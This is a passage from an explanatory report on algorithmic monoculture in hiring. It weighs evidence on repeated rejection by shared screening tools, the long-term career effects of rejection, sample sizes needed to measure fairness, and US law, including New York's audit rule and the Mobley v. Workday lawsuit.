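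*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. The study measured how often language models agreed on multiple-choice questions, beyond what their overall accuracy would predict. When the baseline also accounted for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than predicted. In hiring, a weak applicant is like a hard question, because many independent judges may reject the same person.

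This adjustment can also hide real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they no longer seemed unusually similar, because any mistake the models shared made the question look hard. The similarity became visible when models from other companies were added. The pymetrics records have the same limitation because they come from only one vendor. Someone the games consistently underrate looks the same in the data as someone who would do badly in most jobs.

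Bommasani and colleagues tried to address the problem with data from the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Some of these companies probably used algorithms, but they did not all depend on one vendor. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics, such as age group and club memberships, as coming from one person. The table compares the results with the pymetrics figures and the two calculations above.

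| Share of people rejected every time | Four applications | Ten applications |
|---|---|---|
| pymetrics applicants | 10% | 4% |
| Independent decisions, everyone has a 58% chance | 3% | 0.02% |
| Independent decisions, chances of 15% or 69% | 11% | 4% |
| Fictitious applicants | 29% | 3% |
| Baseline for fictitious applicants | 33% | 6% |

At every number of applications, the fictitious applicants' results were statistically indistinguishable from what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

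The comparison does not settle the question, because Kline and colleagues designed the applications to be about equally appealing to employers. They needed to do this to isolate the effects of characteristics such as race, but it removed the lasting differences in quality that could explain the pymetrics results. A fictitious applicant with a weak application to one company would not necessarily have a weak one to the next, so we would expect roughly independent results even if real people's rejections were closely related.

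The two datasets differ in other ways. Kline and colleagues studied entry-level jobs and recorded whether employers contacted applicants, which they did about a quarter of the time. The pymetrics data include senior jobs and applicants around the world. A better test would follow the same real people as they applied to employers that use different vendors.

Pymetrics probably caused some of the repeated rejections, because its models and game results were shared across employers. When two companies use the same model and cut-off, an applicant rejected by one will always be rejected by the other. Many more people were assessed by different models, and we cannot tell from the study how many of them would have passed another vendor's test or impressed a human recruiter.

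### The same number of jobs

Shared algorithms could cause more people to fail every screen without leaving more people out of work. Hedden and Raghavan point out that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers choose. In the example of three employers and 1,000 applicants, 875 people pass at least one screen if the decisions are unrelated, compared with 500 if they are identical. But if each employer fills 100 posts, 300 people get jobs either way.

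They also consider two employers that each hire one of three candidates. If both use the same ranking, the third-ranked candidate gets no job. If the employers' rankings differ, one candidate still gets no job, and it could be someone both employers rank second. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting no job in either case.

On this view, monoculture mainly changes who misses out. It can still be harmful, because impact fairness concerns who bears the harm as well as the total. But a count of people rejected everywhere would overstate the benefit of using more varied algorithms, because anyone who got a job as a result might displace someone else.

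However, the number of jobs filled may not be fixed. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) models employers that see the same scores and can interview only a few people. Suppose two employers can interview one person each, and the top two candidates have a 90% and an 80% chance of passing. If both employers interview the first candidate and reach the same verdict, they make 0.9 hires between them on average. If they interview different candidates, they make 1.7.

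Employers would therefore benefit from avoiding candidates whom their rivals are likely to interview. But Baek and colleagues find that a firm would need a prohibitive amount of hiring data to work out where competition is strongest, so it would have to get this information from the shared platform. Their model allows only one round of interviews, whereas real employers can go back to their list, so some of these posts would be filled late instead of staying empty. Hedden and Raghavan mention such congestion as a small caveat to their argument.

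### Who misses out, and for how long

Monoculture would be especially worrying if it shut out a whole racial group or one sex. Hedden and Raghavan argue that this could happen whether employers share one algorithm or use several. If every available algorithm ranked some group last, sharing one would guarantee that group's exclusion, while using several might leave its members some openings. If no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could not exclude an entire group, but the combined decisions of several still might.

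They also suggest that discrimination is easier to detect and correct when it comes from one algorithm. The pymetrics case partly supports this, since researchers could use one company's records to examine 156 employers at once. But the company's own pooled analysis had missed the problem. The gaps at individual positions also show that a group can be seriously disadvantaged without being completely excluded.

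Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, object to the exclusion of individuals as well as groups. They argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral wrong, but becomes a moral concern when the same algorithm, or several based on the same data, arbitrarily shuts someone out of a broad range of opportunities. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel later drew on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to argue that people who are shut out could reasonably reject the system if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of moving it to others. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening, which would give more people a chance of being considered by a human.

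Hedden and Raghavan reply that human consideration is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, although an interview may provide practice or encouragement. They also doubt that fairness requires giving everyone a chance when some candidates are better qualified. That reply is weaker if the algorithm does not reliably identify the better-qualified candidates, and Bommasani and colleagues could not check how well the pymetrics models predicted performance.

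The strongest concern for impact fairness is that the same people might be rejected year after year. For the same number of unemployed people, the harm may be greater when a few are unemployed for a long time than when many are unemployed briefly. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance at work. They add that different algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person, especially if together they judge candidates more accurately.

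Their answer does not fit pymetrics well. Its models used only game results, which stayed the same for up to 330 days, so a new qualification would not have changed an applicant's score. After that, applicants could play again, but the published results do not show how much their scores changed or whether applicants rejected one year were rejected the next.

Monoculture also affects people who get jobs. If all employers want the same candidates, those candidates receive several offers, so they can choose the job they like best and may be able to negotiate higher pay. Hedden and Raghavan count this as a possible benefit for workers, but it could widen the gap between these candidates and the people who receive no offers.

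Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that shared algorithms overlook good candidates. Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg developed an early version of it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In that paper's model, two firms each choose between their own algorithm and a more accurate shared one. Both may prefer the shared one, yet hire worse people on average than if each had used its own, because two independent opinions contain more information than one. Hedden and Raghavan also find in simulations that employers with separate information learn more about which candidates are good. A single algorithm that combined all that information did at least as well on most measures, but they doubt it would be easy to build.

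### After the recommendation

The dispute is about who gets jobs, but the pymetrics records stop at the recommendation and do not show who was interviewed, who was hired or what anyone earned. Employers used the recommendations in different ways, and some saw several grades instead of a yes or no. Bommasani and colleagues believe that a negative recommendation usually led to rejection, but they could not check this for individual applicants.

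The records also leave out applications to employers that did not use pymetrics. Even ten rejections or ten recommendations from its models don't show whether a person found a good job or stayed unemployed. In this study, systemic rejection means rejection from every position a person applied to that used pymetrics, which could be a small part of their search.

Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. This would show whether the screen was turning away people who could do the job. If researchers could also follow everyone in the experiment through employment and wage records, they could estimate how much passing the screen changed people's later work and pay. To measure the effect of monoculture itself, they would need to vary how many employers relied on the same vendor and include the people who might be displaced.

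## What a job or a rejection does to a career

Economists have studied how a rejection affects the rest of someone's working life, which the pymetrics records could not show. They looked at other kinds of hiring, and either assigned jobs at random or compared applicants just above and just below a pass mark. Few of these studies involve an algorithm. The studies suggest that one decision often makes little lasting difference but can matter for years to people with few alternatives.

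### A first job as information

Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, hired 952 randomly selected workers on an online marketplace, then gave some a detailed public evaluation of their work and the others a coarse one. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and so did getting the more detailed evaluation.

Pallais argues that hiring an inexperienced worker reveals how good that worker is. When this information is public, other employers can act on it, so the worker benefits but the first employer bears the cost. Suppose that trying out a beginner costs an employer $20 more than the work is worth, and that half of all beginners turn out to be good and earn an extra $100 elsewhere. The trial is worth $50 on average to the beginner, but the employer still refuses because the beginner has no way to pay the $20. Firms therefore hire too few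 inexperienced people, even when each firm's decisions make sense for that firm.

A screening tool trained on employers' past choices could learn their caution about hiring people without work experience. It would look accurate to the employer while denying first jobs to the people who would gain most from them.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of a single automated rejection. Workers in Pallais's experiment got a job and a public rating, whereas an applicant who passes a screen often gets only an interview. Most employers also don't publish reviews of their staff, so a first job elsewhere may give other firms less information about the worker.

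### Missing one shortlist

The closest evidence on the effect of a single automated rejection comes from South Africa. In *Soft Skills and Hiring*, Garlick, Hensel and colleagues (2024) worked with an online platform that matches young people to entry-level jobs. For each vacancy, they randomly chose between two algorithms for ranking applicants. The platform's usual algorithm used education, work experience and distance from the job. The other added a measure of soft skills, based on questionnaires about traits such as perseverance. The employer received the top 20 names, or four names per post if that came to more than 20.

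The researchers could calculate both rankings, so they knew who would have made the shortlist if the other algorithm had been used. They surveyed these people and the shortlisted people a few months later. In preliminary results covering about three-quarters of the planned sample, 43.2% of shortlisted people had some kind of work. The share was 3.1 percentage points lower among those left off. Their average earnings were about 7% lower, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

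Garlick and colleagues then excluded everyone who had been hired for the jobs in question. The employment gap shrank to 0.9 points, indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that missing the shortlist took away people's chance at that job but did not affect their other work.

This second comparison is less reliable than the first. It removes the successful candidates from the shortlisted group but keeps the people left off who would have succeeded if shortlisted. The remaining shortlisted people are therefore probably weaker candidates on average, which could hide some of the harm to those left off. The results also cover only the first few months, although the researchers planned another survey at least a year after each shortlist.

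### Just above and just below a pass mark

Most employers won't choose applicants at random, but many use a test with a pass mark. Applicants who miss the mark by one point are usually very similar to those who just pass. If the two groups' later lives differ sharply, passing is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

*Large-Scale Public Hiring and Labor Market Outcomes* (Bee and Narayan, 2026) uses it to study temporary jobs on the 2010 US census. The Census Bureau received 3.9 million applications for more than 850,000 posts. Applicants took a 30-question multiple-choice test, and only 6% failed. Passing required about ten correct answers, which someone could expect to get by knowing four and guessing the rest.

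The Bureau also ranked people with the same score in random order, and managers interviewed from the top of the list. Bee and Narayan used this as a second natural experiment, comparing people placed high in the random order with those placed low. This comparison covers applicants with a wide range of scores, not only those who barely passed.

| Effect of getting a census job | People near the pass mark | People with equal scores, all levels |
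|---|---|---|
| On having an employer in 2010 | +61 percentage points | +22 percentage points |
| On having an employer later | +28 percentage points in 2023 | None from 2011 |

Most of the people in the last column would have found work in 2010 anyway, so missing a census job did them no lasting harm. People near the pass mark had much worse prospects. Those who got a census job were still more likely to be employed 13 years later than those who didn't, and earned nearly $6,000 a year more on average because more of them were working. Men accounted for all of the long-term effect on employment.

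Averaging over all applicants would have hidden this contrast. As with the imaginary systems Alpha and Beta, the same job is worth much more to someone who has few other chances.

The long-term effect is surprisingly large, given that low-scoring workers earned only about $2,300 from the census on average. People who worked fewer than 40 hours did about as well later as people who worked longer, so practice on the job probably doesn't explain it. Bee and Narayan suggest that passing a background check and holding a position of trust may have reassured other employers. They also note that the hiring took place during and just after a deep recession, and that the effect might differ in a stronger economy.

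Failing the test was also more serious than an ordinary rejection because it generally ruled people out of every census job. People who qualified for at least one list appeared on nine lists on average. The result is therefore a better guide to the harm of systemic rejection than of one rejection among many applications.

### The same rule with different effects by race

The US Army also sets pass marks on a test of verbal and mathematical ability. It rarely accepts anyone below the 31st percentile. Below the 50th, it usually rejects people who have an equivalency certificate instead of a high school diploma, and it often withholds enlistment bonuses. *Army Service in the All-Volunteer Era* (Greenberg, Gudgeon and colleagues, 2021) studied people who applied between 1990 and 2011, including about 1.8 million with scores near one of these two cut-offs.

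Using tax records, Greenberg and colleagues estimated how serving in the Army changed people's earnings 11 to 19 years after they applied.

| Cut-off | Black applicants, per year | White applicants, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 31st percentile | +$5,500 | −$3,000 (not significant) |
| 50th percentile | +$15,000 | +$4,000 (not significant) |

The Army applied the same cut-offs to everyone, but not getting in cost Black applicants far more in earnings. Without Army service, Black applicants near the cut-offs would have earned about $8,000 to $12,000 a year less than comparable white applicants. Service closed nearly all of that gap. Differences in family income, education and local economic conditions did not explain why Black applicants gained more.

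These figures are effects of serving, which are much larger than the effects of passing the test. Some people who passed never joined, and some who failed took the test again and passed. Reaching the lower cut-off raised the chance of enlisting by only ten percentage points. To estimate the effect of serving, the researchers divided the jump in earnings at the cut-off by this jump in enlistment:

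Effect of serving = jump in average earnings / jump in the chance of serving

Over the full 19 years, serving raised earnings by a little over $4,000 a year. Average earnings at the lower cut-off must therefore have jumped by about a tenth of that, or roughly $400. The smaller number is the relevant one for judging a screening tool, because it measures the effect of the screening decision on the average person at the cut-off.

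Greenberg and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of comparing everyone who joined with everyone who didn't. This gave larger estimates, even after they accounted for test scores, possibly because people who joined had advantages missing from the records. An auditor would face the same problem when comparing the careers of everyone an algorithm accepted with those of everyone it rejected.

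Comparisons around a pass mark describe only people near it, and retakes can bias the results. About 15% of the Army applicants took the test more than once, and their most recent scores cluster just above the cut-offs, which puts more of the determined applicants on that side. The researchers avoided this bias by using each applicant's first score on record.

Some hiring software would already allow such a study. With pymetrics, for example, researchers could compare the later employment of applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off. They would need the exact scores and a way to find out what happened to each person.

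### Why one job can shape a career

The type of job also matters. Bruhn, Fabian and colleagues (*Path Dependence in the Labor Market*, 2025) studied 35 test cut-offs that decide which occupations, such as mechanic, cook or computer specialist, Army recruits may enter. Entering an occupation because of a cut-off made people 19 percentage points more likely to be in the same or a closely related occupation up to 20 years later. The effect was 12 percentage points when the researchers counted only work for other employers.

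Some of these paths paid much more than others. Qualifying for work with computers and electronics raised later earnings by an estimated $11,560 a year, although the margin of error was large. Qualifying for warehousing and human resources lowered them by $13,600, compared with the work the same people would otherwise have done. An algorithm that steers women and men towards different first jobs could therefore affect their pay long after they leave those jobs. This is a reason to take gaps in job recommendations seriously even when the difference in starting pay is small.

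Other research finds lasting harm from losing a job or starting work in a recession. Bee and Narayan cite studies that found such harm from job loss at all income levels. According to Bruhn and colleagues, some economists argue that recessions harm young workers largely by pushing them into lower-skilled or lower-paid first jobs.

Losing a job and graduating into a recession are both quite different from a single rejection. A person who loses a job also loses seniority and income, whereas a rejected applicant may still have a job. A recession affects many employers at once, so new graduates cannot simply apply to the next firm. A vendor's software could do comparable harm if it rejected the same people at most firms in an industry, but a rejection by one firm would not.

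### Keeping track of people who were turned down

An employer seldom knows what happened to the people it rejected, and new trials often have the same gap. Ali (2026), in *AI Integration in Hiring*, registered an experiment that randomly assigns 1,304 applicants to AI-assisted or ordinary CV screening, with or without training in AI skills. It will record performance reviews for up to a year, but only for the people who get jobs. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a system can look perfectly fair among accepted people while treating groups unequally overall.

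Government records can fill this gap because they cover people whether or not a particular firm hired them. Bee and Narayan could link more than 99% of census applicants to their records, which include annual pay up to 2023. Greenberg and colleagues matched 98.9% of eligible Army applicants to Social Security records. Two of the AI interview trials relied on LinkedIn profiles, which are less complete.

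The main difficulty is getting access to the data. These studies had co-authors in the Census Bureau or the Treasury, and the Bureau reviewed Bee and Narayan's results before publication to protect confidentiality. A private firm would have to give a government agency enough personal details to identify each applicant. Even inside government, data agreements prevented Greenberg and colleagues from linking tax records to disability benefits and college degrees, so they had to analyse those outcomes separately.

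Tax records are also incomplete. The form that US employers file for each employee gives total pay for the year, but not hours, job security or whether the worker wanted the job. It doesn't cover self-employment either. About 15% of shortlisted people in Garlick and colleagues' survey were self-employed, and a study based only on employers' forms would have counted many of them as out of work.

Linked records can also supply information that applicants leave out, such as race, which most pymetrics applicants did not state. Bee and Narayan took applicants' sex and race from their census answers instead of asking them. This method would let researchers compare groups without giving employers sensitive information. It works less well for recent migrants and others who did not answer the census. Categories also change over time, and Bee and Narayan used race data only from the 2010 census because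 the 2000 census had collected it differently.

### Predicting the long run from the short run

Nobody wants to wait 19 years to learn whether a hiring tool is fair. One alternative is to measure something sooner, such as employment after one year, and use older records to work out what it implies for later earnings:

Predicted effect = average of h(S) with the decision − average of h(S) without it

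Here S is the short-term result and h(S) is the average later earnings of people who had that result in the past. Suppose people employed after one year earned an average of $34,000 nine years later, and those out of work earned $22,000. If passing a screen raises employment after one year by three percentage points, the predicted effect on later earnings is 0.03 × ($34,000 − $22,000), or $360 a year.

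The prediction requires that the decision affects later earnings only through the short-term result. The prediction would be too low if passing the screen also led to a better kind of job, and too high if people employed after a year earned more later mainly because they were more skilled. The old relationship between early and later results must also hold for the people in the new study.

The Army results show how misleading it can be to judge fairness by early earnings. At the higher cut-off, serving raised Black and white applicants' earnings by similar amounts in the first few years, but the gains eventually diverged to $15,000 a year for Black applicants and $4,000 for white applicants. At the lower cut-off, the gain from serving faded from about $11,000 a year in the first three years to about $2,000 after 15 to 19 years, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

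In the census results, the employment effect disappeared within a year for applicants as a whole but lasted at least 13 years for those near the pass mark. A single formula for everyone would therefore be wrong for at least one of these groups. Estimating separate formulas requires long records on many people in each group, including groups that employers rarely hired in the past.

The type of job may predict later earnings better than early pay does. For each Army occupation, Bruhn and colleagues looked up what people in related civilian careers went on to earn. When a cut-off moved people into occupations with higher expected earnings by this measure, their actual earnings 11 to 20 years later were about 77 cents higher for each extra dollar expected. This is an average over many cut-offs, so the forecast could still be wrong for a particular group or employer. It also depends on occupations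 continuing to pay as they did in the past.

### When one person's job is another person's loss

Random assignment can give a misleading estimate of a programme's effect when applicants compete for the same jobs. Suppose a randomly chosen half of a city's job seekers get help from an employment programme, and 43% of them find stable jobs, compared with 39% of the others. The programme appears to raise stable employment by four percentage points. But if 40% of each group would have found stable jobs without the programme, it raised the rate by three points among those it helped and lowered it by one point among the others, so the average gain across all job seekers is only one point.

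To measure whether helping some job seekers hurts others, researchers need places where nobody got help. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, ran an experiment on job placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers to help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose who would get help in each market. Comparing people without help in different markets shows whether they lose out when more of their competitors receive it.

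After eight months, people who had been offered help were significantly more likely to have a stable job. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues report in a 2012 working paper that these gains did not last and seem to have come partly at the expense of job seekers without help. This displacement was worst where jobs were scarce and where participants competed mainly with other educated workers. Overall, the programme did very little good, though an ordinary trial comparing people within one city would have made it look like a success.

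Researchers could study a screening algorithm in the same way by varying the share of employers that use it in each city. They would then compare women across cities, including those who never encountered the algorithm, and do the same for men. This would show, for example, whether a tool that helped some women did so at the expense of other women.

Such a study would be hard to run. It would need many markets, because adding applicants in the same few cities would only slightly improve its ability to detect effects. A vendor and many competing employers would also have to accept random assignment. Remote jobs would be especially hard to study because their applicants do not compete within one city.

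Helping some applicants get hired does not always displace an equal number of others, because the number of jobs can change. In the South African trial, the soft-skills ranking raised the average number of people who started work from about 1.0 to 1.4 per vacancy. Hires of people without experience rose by about 43%, while hires of experienced people did not clearly change. The ranking therefore seems to have created opportunities for beginners without simply taking them from others, although the trial did not track other firms' hiring.

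### How many people a study needs

Passing a screen usually has a much smaller effect than getting a job. Suppose passing raises the chance of being hired by five percentage points, and being hired raises later employment by 22 points, as it did in 2010 for census applicants with equal scores. If passing has no other effect, it raises later employment by 0.05 × 22, or 1.1 points, which takes a large sample to detect.

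For a yes-or-no outcome such as having a job, a trial with two groups of equal size needs about

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / δ²

people in each group. Here p is the share who would have a job anyway and δ is the effect to detect. The 15.7 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. With the South African figures, p is 0.43 and δ is 0.031, so n is about 4,000, or 8,000 people in total. Garlick and colleagues had 8,155.

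Measuring impact fairness is harder than measuring an average effect because it requires estimating the difference between the effects on two groups. If women and men each make up half the sample, the estimate for each sex has twice the variance of an estimate based on everyone. The variance of the difference is the sum of those two variances, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. If one group is a tenth of applicants, it takes about 11 times as many.

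| Size of effect (percentage points) | People needed to detect the effect | To detect an equally large difference between women and men | To detect it between a 10% minority and everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 89,000 |
| 1.0 | 77,000 | 308,000 | 855,000 |
| 0.5 | 308,000 | 1.2 million | 3.4 million |

The last figure is about the size of the entire pymetrics dataset. Threshold comparisons need even more people, because only those near the cut-off are useful. Despite having 1.8 million applicants near their cut-offs, Greenberg and colleagues could not draw conclusions about Hispanic applicants. The range of plausible effects of service on their annual earnings was more than $30,000 wide at the lower cut-off and $46,000 at the higher one.

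Most hiring trials are far too small for this purpose. Ali's registration gives 0.40 standard deviations as the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. For an employment rate of 43%, that would be about 20 percentage points, more than six times the effect of missing a shortlist in South Africa. Finding no significant difference between women and men in such a trial would be very weak evidence that its effects were fair.

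Combining data from many employers can make estimates more precise. Bruhn and colleagues found that single cut-offs gave imprecise estimates of earnings, so they looked for patterns across all 35. But an average over many decisions can hide harm at one employer, much as pymetrics's pooled figures hid gaps at individual positions.

### Discouragement and other unrecorded harms

Rejection may also make people feel worse, lower their expectations or stop them applying. Employment records do not measure these effects directly, and neither does the French job-search model. Bied and colleagues used the vacancies people applied for to infer how disappointed those people expected to be if rejected, which may differ from how they feel after a tenth refusal.

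In the South African survey, people left off the shortlist were willing to accept wages about 2.7% lower than shortlisted people were, and expected to earn about 2.3% less. Discouragement could explain this, but so could higher hopes among those who got the job. When the researchers excluded the people who were hired, the differences were slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant. Lower expectations could help someone find work sooner but at lower pay, so measuring only employment might make the effect look beneficial.

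A study that measures only earnings can also miss other harms, such as damage to health. Army service raised earnings on average, but it also made people about 25 percentage points more likely to receive disability compensation. Part of that increase reflects veterans' access to a more generous benefits system, and the increase for severe disability was only about four percentage points.

Surveys before and after a decision could measure stress and confidence, and random assignment would separate the effect of rejection from that of already being in difficulty. But few people may reply, as in the call-centre trial, and the most discouraged may be the least likely to. Paying people to respond and contacting them repeatedly would help, but this quickly gets expensive when a study needs tens of thousands of participants.

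Job platforms can observe some changes in behaviour without a survey. Garlick and colleagues can see how many jobs each person views, how many applications they send and the days they are active. A drop in activity after a rejection could mean that someone has given up or found work elsewhere. Researchers would have to link the platform's logs to employment records to tell which.

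## What the law asks employers to measure

Tracking rejected applicants through tax records would go far beyond what the law requires of employers. US discrimination law focuses mainly on how often employers select people from different groups, so employers collect selection rates and occasionally publish them. European law mentions harm to people's lives, but its main duty to assess that harm does not apply to most private employers.

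### The 1978 guidelines

The US approach goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. For certain jobs, the company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with performing the job. The Court ruled against the company without proof that it intended to discriminate, because Congress had directed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The consequence at issue was exclusion from the jobs, not its effect on workers' later earnings.

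In 1978, four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines, using a selection procedure with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated the procedure by showing that it relates to the job.

One common way to validate a test is to check whether people with high scores go on to perform well at work. The guidelines therefore cover outcomes after the hiring decision, but these outcomes measure what Kasy and Abebe call merit, which matters to the employer. A firm could validate a test thoroughly without learning anything about the lives of the people it rejected.

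Disparate impact cases under Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, have three steps. Applicants first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. The last step, like impact fairness, requires a comparison policy, but lawyers compare who would be selected under each practice, not how people would fare afterwards.

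### Federal enforcement in 2026

The federal government no longer supports the guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by Justice Department lawyers dated 9 June, concludes that they are unconstitutional. The lawyers argue that employers who can be liable for unequal selection rates alone will choose people by race to protect themselves. They cite the New Haven, Connecticut, fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it.

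The Justice Department's opinion would make disparate impact much harder to prove. An employer would need only a rational business purpose to justify a practice, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than an outside factor, caused the disparity. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, argue that Supreme Court decisions have long allowed enforcement of the disparate impact rules as written. They also object that the department relies heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

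Agencies have begun to act on the new view. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations on 31 July, though NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, expects little practical effect on private employers. The EEOC plans to withdraw its version of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and leave other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

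Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal Title VII, so applicants could still sue, though perhaps without much federal help. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, even before a 2025 executive order made disparate impact claims a low priority for federal agencies.

In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which larger employers and some other organisations count their workers by race and sex. These reports never covered rejected applicants, but they can show that a group is largely missing from a workforce.

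### New York City's published audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, and must post a summary of the audit's figures online.

If the tool accepts or rejects people, the auditor reports the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor reports each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the overall median.

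The scoring rate can miss a large gap among the people an employer selects. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

The audits don't cover age or disability, whether the tool predicts good work, whether anyone got a job, or what happened to the people it screened out. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. City rules also let auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which could hide problems in individual positions, as pymetrics's pooled figures did.

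*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do so, and an employer with a poor impact ratio has a reason to decide that its tool does not.

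Official checks have been weak too. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. But a state comptroller's review in December 2025 showed that city officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

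### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US lawsuit over hiring software is against a vendor, Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there. His complaint also alleges that Workday's screening tools incorporate pymetrics.

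Workday argued that discrimination law did not apply to it because it only supplies software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She found that Workday was not an employment agency, since the plaintiff, Mobley, did not allege that it finds candidates for employers. But she found that it could be the employers' agent if, as he alleges, they gave it the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others.

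Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker has no part in that decision. She also gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. If only employers could be liable, and they knew nothing about the design, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

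Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. His disparate impact claims on race, age and disability went ahead. Judge Lin compared his record of rejections to one employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants like him.

That was enough at an early stage, when a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, but it would be much weaker as proof. All the rejections were of one man, so a single weakness in his applications could explain many of them, just as weak applicants could explain some of the repeated rejections by pymetrics. To prove an effect on a group, the plaintiffs need data on many people.

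Most of the case has survived since then, and other applicants have joined it. In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately.

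In June, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a vendor can also be directly liable under California law for its own part in hiring, even for applicants who live elsewhere.

### What counts as a rejection

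The plaintiffs have to define "selected" before they can calculate a selection rate. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically.

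One of the tools labels each applicant's skills as a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match for the job. Lin did not decide whether any label below "strong" counts as a denied recommendation. The answer could determine whether there is adverse impact, as this invented example shows.

| | Of 100 applicants under 40 | Of 100 applicants aged 40 and over | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong" only | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
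| "Strong" or "good" | 60 | 55 | 0.92 |
| "Strong", "good" or "fair" | 85 | 85 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule on the first definition and passes it on the other two. The right definition depends on which labels led employers to interview people, and that may differ between employers.

The plaintiffs may also struggle to get the data. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records. Under Workday's contracts, those records belong to the employers (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so the plaintiffs might have to seek them from employers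 one by one.

Workday is now trying to break up the group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two court filings from 10 November. Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. Separately, it opposes the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability, which it says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers.

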